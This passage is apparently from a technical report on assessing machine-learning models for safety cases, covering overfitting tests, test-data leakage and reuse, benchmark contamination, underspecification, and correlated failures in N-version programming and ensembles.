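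On 12 benchmark data sets, Yu and colleagues compared models chosen by this score with models chosen by cross-validation. For most of the data sets, the two methods' models had a more than 90% probability of performing within 2.5 points of each other. The label test took about as long as three-fold cross-validation and was clearly faster than ten-fold. It tended to choose simpler models, but sometimes they were too simple, and its choice of settings was unstable. These faults were worse when the models predicted a person's sex from up to 4,950 brain-scan measurements. The more measurements the models used, the more likely cross-validation was to find the better one. The largest of the three brain-scan data sets had only 764 people, so the label test did worst when data were scarce, which is when developers have most reason to want a test that spares their data.

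### Neurons that respond to one class

Guidance on autonomous systems from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, mentions groups of neurons that respond to a single class as a possible sign of memorisation. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average activity for all the others. A unit with an average of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

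Their evidence for a link with overfitting, however, comes from a different measurement. They switched off a growing share of a network's units in random order and recorded how quickly its accuracy on the training data fell. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised worst also lost accuracy faster than the five that generalised best.

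To turn this into a test, Morcos and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of units switched off and measured the area under the curve. Across 192 networks with different settings, this area had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. When they used it repeatedly to choose from 48 random settings, it picked the best setting only 13% of the time but one of the best five 83% of the time, and the chosen network was on average 1 point less accurate than the best. In a small network for handwritten digits, the area began to fall when training and test loss diverged. These results are encouraging, but they come from small image sets, and Morcos and colleagues call for further work on harder ones. Dropout would complicate the test, because even a memorising network trained with it keeps its accuracy until the test switches off more units than dropout did.

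Class selectivity did much worse. If selective units held memorised examples or were otherwise important, removing them should have had an unusual effect. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.43 in networks for CIFAR-10. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) found a strong relationship in early layers that faded in deeper ones, and none on ImageNet. It also found high selectivity in the last layer before the classifier even in good networks, which is unsurprising because the classes have to become separate somewhere in the network.

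Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether selectivity affects accuracy by adding a term to the training loss that raised or lowered selectivity. Raising it reduced test accuracy in every model and data set. Lowering it improved accuracy by more than 2% in one network, and in another they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Too much selectivity can therefore do harm, but an assessor cannot use a count of single-class neurons to determine whether a given model is overfitted, and the test that switches units off has better support.

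### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether an example was in the training data. The attack's success is usually measured by its advantage, which is the share of training examples the attacker correctly calls members minus the share of other examples the attacker wrongly calls members. Yeom and colleagues analysed how these attacks relate to overfitting in 2018, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite them for the warning that an overfitted network may leak sensitive training data.

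The connection is exact for the simplest attack, which calls an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The advantage is then

$$(1-\hat R) - (1-R) = R - \hat R = G$$

Consider a membership-inference attack that guesses an example was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. Against the model with 0.5% training error and 2.0% test error, its advantage is 1.5 points, which equals the gap between the two error rates, so the attack adds no information. Attacks that use the model's confidence can reveal more. Suppose the same model has a confidence above 0.99 on 95% of its training examples but on only 60% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that every example above 0.99 was in the training set has an advantage of 35 points, which exposes memorisation that the error rates don't show.

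An assessor needs a sample of the training data and a sample of other examples from the same source. If all the training examples date from before 2025 and all the others from later, the attack may be detecting only the date. With 1,000 examples in each sample, an advantage of less than about 4 points could be chance. A high advantage is a clear warning about privacy but a weaker one about safety, because a model can memorise its training data and still predict well. Even if the average advantage is low, the model may have memorised a few unusual examples.

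### Reading the training history

Developers already record validation loss during training, so plotting it requires no extra measurements. Li and colleagues built a detector, OverfitGuard, that classifies these curves automatically. To obtain examples, they trained 12 small network designs on 36 data sets for 1,000 passes each. Two of them labelled the 432 resulting curves by eye and discarded the doubtful ones, which left 44 curves that showed overfitting and 375 that did not. One of the best versions of the detector stretches a new curve to match the labelled ones and gives it the label of the closest match.

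OverfitGuard was tested on 40 training histories from published papers that state whether the model was overfitted. It reached an average F-score of 0.91, where the F-score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found. A simpler method, which raises the alarm when training and validation loss stop moving together, reached 0.86. The difference is small, at only two histories. OverfitGuard was right on 37, finding 26 of the 29 overfitted models and raising no false alarms, while the simpler method was right on 35, finding 25 and raising one false alarm.

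Getting 37 of the 40 histories right would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 98%, even if the histories were independent. They are not, because 20 of the 29 overfitted ones come from the study of robust overfitting by Rice and colleagues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that 40 histories may be too few for general claims. One version of their detector itself overfitted the simulated curves, with a perfect score on them but only 0.67 on the published ones.

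OverfitGuard can also determine when to stop training. With a window of 40 passes, it found the best model in 83% of runs and stopped a median of 27 passes after that model. Early stopping with a patience of 40 stopped 40 passes after the best model it returned, and the average accuracy was the same. With a window of 20 passes, OverfitGuard found the best model in 78% of runs, while early stopping with a patience of 20 found it in fewer than half. Above a patience of 80, early stopping nearly always found the best model, though most of these runs lasted only about 200 passes.

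The detector can only find problems that show up in the curve. If copies of the same example end up in both training and validation data, the curve looks healthy, as Li and colleagues point out. The curve can mislead even when the data are clean. For the network that Guo and colleagues tracked, an alarm based on log-loss would have correctly indicated that calibration was getting worse, but wrongly suggested that accuracy was too. For the language models that Springer and colleagues studied, the pre-training curve would not have shown the harm that appeared after fine-tuning.

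### Theoretical bounds

Can mathematics guarantee a small gap without any test data? For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the expected error exceeding the error on $n$ independent examples by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Training, however, chooses among many possible models. If $b$ bits are enough to store any of them, there are at most $2^b$, and the probability that the inequality fails for at least one is at most $2^b e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

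$$R(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a network with one million 32-bit parameters, trained on 50,000 examples, with $\delta$ = 0.05, the square root is about 14.9. The bound therefore guarantees only that the gap is below 1,490 percentage points, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100. To guarantee a gap of 1.5 points from 50,000 examples, the model would have to fit into 28 bits, fewer than the 32 used by a single parameter. With the original network, the same guarantee would require about 49 billion examples.

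The bound is loose because it holds for every model that the bits could describe, including those that memorise random labels. Tighter bounds use the fact that training reaches only some of these models. For example, if a network can be compressed to 10,000 bits in a format fixed before anyone saw the data, the guaranteed gap falls to 26 points. PAC-Bayes bounds instead grow with how far training has moved the model from a starting assumption. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used them to obtain a guarantee well below 100% for networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters on handwritten digits, although it was still several times the error they measured. Such results help to explain why large networks generalise, but guarantees of 16% or 26% are too weak for a safety case that requires an error below 2.5%.

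The same formula also shows why test data are valuable. The developers did not use them to choose the model, so the formula has to cover only one model and $b$ is zero. With 10,000 test examples, it guarantees that the expected error is at most 1.2 points above the test error. The ordinary margin of 0.27 points is narrower because it uses the fact that the measured error is small. Both figures assume, as any bound of this kind must, that the inputs in service come from the same source as the test data.

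### What an assessor needs for each test

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Test error with a margin, errors on subsets | The model's outputs, and labelled examples that the assessor has collected |
| Gap between training and test error | The same, and the training data or the developer's figure for training error |
| Disturbed new inputs | The model's outputs and labelled examples |
| Disturbed training inputs | The model's outputs and a sample of the training data |
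| Membership inference | The model's outputs, preferably with confidences, and a sample of the training data |
| Training history | The developer's log of validation loss |
| Cross-validation, retraining with wrong labels | All the training data, the training program and the computing power to run it |
| Switching units off, class selectivity | The model's internals and labelled examples |
| Theoretical bounds | The training error, the number of training examples and a description of the possible models |

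An outside assessor who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can measure test error, errors on subsets and sensitivity to disturbed new inputs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues stress that the shift-and-rotate test also works on a model that a third party offers only through an interface. But their version shifts and rotates the training images, so the developer has to supply a sample of them. Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss also require the model's parameters.

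Tests of the finished model alone can show that it makes too many errors on night scenes, but they cannot show whether it would have made fewer with less training. To find that out, an assessor should ask for several snapshots saved during training. The assessor only needs to be able to query them, because comparing snapshots on the same labelled scenes requires neither their parameters nor their training data.

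## Can the test data themselves be trusted?

Comparing a model's errors on training data with its errors on other data is informative only if the other data are new to the model and its developers. In its guidance *Sufficiency of training data*, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to show that performance does not fall significantly between training and test data. If the test set contains copies of training examples, a model that has memorised them meets this requirement easily. The test set can also be too small, because developers have a limited number of labelled examples and cannot use all of them for testing.

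### Dividing 20,000 images

Suppose a developer has 20,000 labelled images, and halving the training data would raise the model's expected error by a quarter. The table compares four ways to divide the images. The last column is the expected error plus the 95% margin of the test result, which is roughly the error limit that a typical test result would support.

| Training | Validation | Test | Expected error (%) | Margin (points) | Supported limit (%) |
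|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.89 | 1.04 | 3.93 |
| 16,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3.29 | 0.55 | 3.84 |
| 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3.75 | 0.48 | 4.23 |

The developer gets the best model by training on 18,000 images, but then cannot demonstrate how good it is. Reducing the training set to 8,000 makes the measurement precise but the model worse. The best compromise here is 16,000 training images, and it would shift towards more test data if extra training images improved the model less.

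A validation set with too few images leads to bad choices during development. Suppose that two settings produce models with expected error rates of 3.0% and 3.5%, and that on 4% of images one model is right and the other wrong. With 2,000 validation images, the developer picks the worse setting about 13% of the time. With 500, this rises to about 29%.

### Video frames and patients

These margins assume that the images are independent, which video frames are not. Suppose the 20,000 images are 200 clips of 100 consecutive frames, and the developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training. The chance that neither neighbour of a test frame is in the training data is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model can do well on this test by memorising scenes.

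The developer should assign whole clips instead, for example 160 to training, 20 to validation and 20 to testing. The 2,000 test frames are then new, but they still resemble one another. If errors on frames from the same clip have a correlation of $\rho$, and each clip has $c$ frames, the variance of the measured error grows by a factor of

$$1 + (c-1)\rho$$

With $c=100$ and $\rho=0.1$, this factor is 10.9. The 2,000 frames then give about as much information as 183 independent images, and the margin of error widens from 0.75 to 2.5 points. Clips from the same drive may also have to stay together.

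One patient's records can legitimately be split between the training and test data only if the claim being tested is about patients already in the training data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, although some patients had images in both sets.

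### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as one of eight types of leakage. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that arises from data collection, sampling or processing. The relationship will be missing in service, so the test result usually overstates how well the model will perform there.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Reporting the error on the training data |
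| Processing training and test data together | Copying rare examples before dividing the data, so that copies end up on both sides |
| Choosing the model's inputs using the test data | Keeping the measurements that best predict the outcome in the whole data set |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
| Inputs that the model should not have | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
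| Test data older than the training data | Predicting past events with a model trained on later ones |
| Related examples in both sets | Images of the same patient |
| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Choosing inputs using the whole data set can make pure noise seem predictive. Suppose a developer has data on 100 patients, half of them ill, with 5,000 yes-or-no measurements that are really coin tosses. The measurement that best matches the diagnoses will match about 68 of them by luck. If the developer picks that measurement first and then sets aside 20 patients for testing, it will be right for about 68% of the test patients but only 50% of new patients.

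Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on had examined only the papers' text, not their code or data. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts do not give a rate for machine learning as a whole. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers about law, and another found them in 18 of 122 papers about neuroimaging.

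Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where four papers had reported that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and after it was corrected, the complex models were not substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so an assessor needs the data and the code that processed them. They propose a 21-question form on which researchers must justify the claim that each type of leakage is absent. Their survey covers scientific papers, and the rate of leakage in safety-critical products may be quite different.

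### Using one test set many times

Even a perfectly separate test set becomes less reliable with use. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because choosing the model with the lowest test error causes the same bias as choosing a snapshot in early stopping. If $k$ models have the same expected error $p$ and make their errors independently, the best result on $n$ test examples is too low by about

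$$a_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ standard normal values, which is 1.54 for 10 models, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With $p$ = 3% and 2,000 test images, the bias is 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points respectively. Testing 100 models can therefore make a 3% error rate look like 2%, but testing another 900 adds little more bias.

The damage can be much greater if developers use earlier results to design later models. For k models tested on n examples, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the error in the scores as on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the models are fixed in advance, but up to $\sqrt{k/n}$ if they depend on earlier scores. Suppose that someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and sees only the score of each set. The best set will score about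 51.6%. If the person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question, the vote will score about 60% on this test but only about 50% on new questions.

### Two replications

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. (For ImageNet, most used the official validation set as test data.) Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the harm in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new test sets than on the old ones.

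| Data set | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110-layer ResNet | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | 152-layer ResNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

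Chance cannot explain drops this large. Repeated use of the old test sets probably doesn't explain them either. Developers of the newest models had the most earlier scores to learn from, so those models' scores should have fallen most. But the better models' scores fell less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

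Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. They asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, then built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers had picked the images. On the set with an average selection rate of 93%, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower at 85% and 11.8 points lower at 73%. The images in all three sets came from the same source and had correct labels. The original images had a selection rate of 71%, closest to that of the set with the largest drop, so selection rate can't fully explain why the original images were easier.

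This experiment cannot rule out that reuse lowered every model's score by about the same number of points. Testing for that requires new data from exactly the same source, which Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, has. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the organisers rank them at the end on another part. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared results on the two parts in over a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by this.

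However, reuse is sometimes harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings. In about 40% of them, continuing the search led to settings that scored better on validation data but did worse on new data than settings already found.

The replications are less reassuring for a safety case than for research. Researchers mostly want to know which of two models is better, and the old test sets still gave the correct ranking. A safety case usually depends on the error rate itself, which nearly tripled for the best CIFAR-10 model, from 1.6% to 4.5%, on new images that Recht and colleagues had tried to make equivalent to the old ones.

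### Why reuse did so little harm

The formula for the bias assumed that models make their errors independently. Mania and colleagues tested this on 66 ImageNet classifiers, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and independent errors would agree on a share

$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

of the images, which averaged 62% over all pairs. The actual average was 85%.

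Such agreement makes the bias smaller, as it does for snapshots from one training run. If every pair of equally good models agrees on a share $\eta$ of the images, the bias from choosing the best of $k$ becomes

$$a_k\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{2n}}$$

If the errors are independent, this equals the earlier formula. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search for CIFAR-10 network designs that used earlier results to choose new candidates. Twenty of its candidates, averaging 96.8% accuracy, agreed on 97.5% of images, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. At that level of agreement, choosing the best of the 100 models with 3% error would bias the result by 0.6 points instead of 1.0.

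Mania and colleagues calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. For models fixed in advance, the standard calculation allows about 257,000, and accounting for the similarity between models allows roughly four times as many. Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. They also point to other factors, such as researchers ignoring results that did not improve on the previous best. They leave open why the models are so similar and whether the same holds outside image classification.

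Low diversity among the models helps keep the test set reliable, but it makes combining them less useful. All 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the images, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer.

### Contaminated benchmarks

The image classifiers in these studies had not trained on the test images. But developers train language models on text and code from the internet, where many published tests are available with their answers. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and it can raise scores even if no developer intends it.

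The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the program code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of the benchmark, which OpenAI itself had created. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A second check looked for cases in which GPT-5's questions had given away too much.

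Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had serious faults. For example, some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected correct fixes. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected difficult problems. But if a model could not solve any of the 82 faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

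Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but these effects do not simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that an equally capable model without that knowledge would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter it could only have known from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the best score's improvement over the previous six months. The audit does not establish how much of that improvement came from contamination.

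OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same method had found less contamination there and no complete copy of a fix. But in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. A replacement for a contaminated test may therefore be faulty too, so somebody has to check its answers.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even with new, correctly labelled test data from the right source, a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained several copies of the same design that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same test error, but they differed much more on "stress tests", such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of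 camera missing from the training data.

Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in a data set are on marked crossings. One detector learns to recognise people and another relies partly on the stripes, and both miss 2% of the pedestrians in the test data. At roadworks, where people walk in the carriageway, the first misses 3% and the second misses 20%. Neither detector is overfitted in the usual sense, because the link between people and stripes also holds in new images from the same source, so a larger test set from that source would not reveal the difference between the detectors.

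This is compatible with the finding by Recht and colleagues that models kept their ranking on new images. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original conditions and compared models whose test scores differed widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with tied test scores, using stress tests that change something the training data left open. An assessor can check for underspecification by asking the developer to train the model several times with different random numbers and comparing the copies on conditions from the hazard analysis. If the copies disagree, the test error alone cannot justify choosing one of them.

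### Independent test data

The most direct remedy for leakage, reuse and contamination is for someone other than the developers to collect the test data and keep them secret. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019), an early edition of the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance, reserves the term "verification data" for such a set and uses "test data" for data that the development team may have. Assessors therefore need to ask who has had access to a test set, whatever it is called. For a model trained on internet text, they should also write new questions instead of collecting published ones.

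Independent test data can still be unrepresentative. In the experiments with crowd workers, the choice of correctly labelled images alone changed average accuracy by 14 points, so two honest assessors could obtain quite different error rates for the same model. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that results from any test set are difficult to extend to all the conditions in which a system will operate. They propose listing those conditions, checking which combinations (such as snow and low sun) are missing from the test data, and adding examples of them. In two small case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, measured performance fell after they enlarged the test sets this way. Many combinations will still be missing, so they also recommend a monitor that restricts the model's output on unfamiliar inputs in service.

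Independent test data also become less trustworthy with reuse. If an assessor reports which images a model got wrong, the developers can correct those errors, and the set becomes validation data. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less. Suppose the requirement is an error of at most 4%, the assessor has 2,000 independent test images, and an unacceptable model should have at most a 5% chance of passing. For a single attempt, the measured error must be at most about 3.3%. If the developers may try up to ten times, the assessor can allow a 0.5% chance on each attempt, which lowers the pass mark to about 2.9%. This keeps the overall chance within 5% however the developers use the earlier verdicts, provided they learn nothing else about the test images. However, a good model with a true error of 3% would fail any one attempt more often than not.

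## Why do the members of an ensemble fail on the same inputs?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models into one, for example by taking a majority vote. A vote corrects a mistake only if most members get that input right. If three models each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more of them fail together on about 0.03% of inputs, so the vote fails about one-thirtieth as often as a single model. If all three fail on the same 1%, the vote fails as often as a single model. Software engineers encountered this problem with hand-written programs in the 1980s, and the theory they developed also applies to learned models.

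### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, and a voter accepts the majority's output. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

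Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

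The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one failure on a given input are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the probability of two or more is $P = 1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 inputs in a million on which several versions fail. Knight and Leveson counted $K$ = 1,255. To judge whether chance could explain the excess over $n$ = 1,000,000 tests, they computed

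$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}} = 100.51$$

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight of the 27 versions failed together on each of two inputs.

A pair of versions could fail together far more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Writing the programs at different universities did not prevent common faults either, since in a preliminary analysis all the common faults involved versions from both universities.

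The mistakes behind such failures were often subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did. But versions with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made versions fail together only eight times.

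### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They considered it a classroom exercise without proper development discipline. They thought its six-page specification left little room for diversity and its 200 acceptance tests were inadequate. A later UCLA experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

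In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults does not matter, because a voter compares outputs. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had caused joint failures. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA team had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Their specification was short because they had deliberately left out instructions on how to solve the problem, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and so left programmers fewer choices. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which had Kelly on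 its team and reached the same conclusion as their experiment.

The reply succeeds because Knight and Leveson had rejected independence only for one small problem programmed by students, and had said that the result might not extend to other programs. The critics may still be right that stricter development removes some shared faults, but they offered no controlled comparison to show it.

Redundancy still reduced failures in the experiment. A majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. This is an improvement of nearly twenty times, but it would have been several hundred times if the programs had failed independently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), consider this typical. They conclude from this experiment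 and a larger one with programs from a software competition that diversity reduces failures by one or two orders of magnitude on average.

Developers cannot simply test whether the components of their own system fail independently. If two components each fail once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than this would take about 300 million test inputs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

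### Difficulty

Why would programs fail together if their authors never spoke to each other? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that does not require any contact between the teams. Imagine all the versions that programmers might write for a specification. Let the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ be the share of those versions that fail on it. (Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors.) If inputs arrive according to a fixed distribution $Q$, a version picked at random fails with probability

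$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,\theta(x)$$

Now pick two versions independently. On a particular input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}\,\theta(x)^2 = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\theta(x)$$

The last step uses only the definition of variance. If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be $p^2$, so the variance of difficulty is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds that prediction. The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Real inputs differ in difficulty, so versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even when their authors work in complete isolation.

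Suppose that 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0109 |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.0109² | 0.00012 |
| Both fail, according to the model | 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² | 0.0010 |

Joint failures are about eight times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently, and 99.9% of them occur on the difficult inputs. If the first version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the chance that the second version also fails rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails on 0.28% of inputs, about a quarter of the failure rate of a single version. If failures were independent, it would be about a thirtieth.

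Among the 27 programs, an average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, whereas squaring the average failure rate of 0.0007 gives 0.5 in a million. Under the model, the difference of 12.5 in a million is an estimate of the variance of difficulty.

Even highly reliable versions can fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. On inputs where most versions fail, voting increases the failure rate. If each version has a 60% chance of failing on an input, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and this approaches 100% as more versions are added.

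According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made them cheap to write. But if all the versions come from the same process, generating more of them does not change how difficult each input is. A majority vote will still fail on inputs that more than half of the versions get wrong.

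These results are averages over all the pairs that developers might have produced, so a particular pair can do better and may have no joint failures at all. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that the variance is hard to estimate in practice, so the model is more useful for explaining dependence than for predicting the reliability of a given system.

### Versions built by different methods

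Eckhardt and Lee's versions all come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let developers build each version by a different method, so that an input can be difficult for one method and easy for the other. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties under methods A and B, a version from each fails on the same input with probability

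$$\mathbb{E}\,\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two methods each have a difficulty of 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.001 on the rest. If they find the same tenth difficult, joint failures occur on 0.10% of inputs, as before. If they find completely different inputs difficult, the figure drops to 0.002%, about a sixth of what independence predicts. If more than a tenth of the inputs that are difficult for A are also difficult for B, the pair fails together more often than independence predicts. Keeping the overlap below that level is hard, since rain and darkness make most things harder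 for any method that relies on a camera.

Using two methods can help even if the pair does not reach independence. The average joint failure rate of two same-method pairs (A with A and B with B) exceeds that of the mixed pair by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(\theta_A(x)-\theta_B(x)\big)^2$$

which is never negative. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of the two alternatives, though it may be worse than the better one. If A fails on 0.1% of inputs and B on 10%, pairing a version from A with a version from B is likely to be a mistake.

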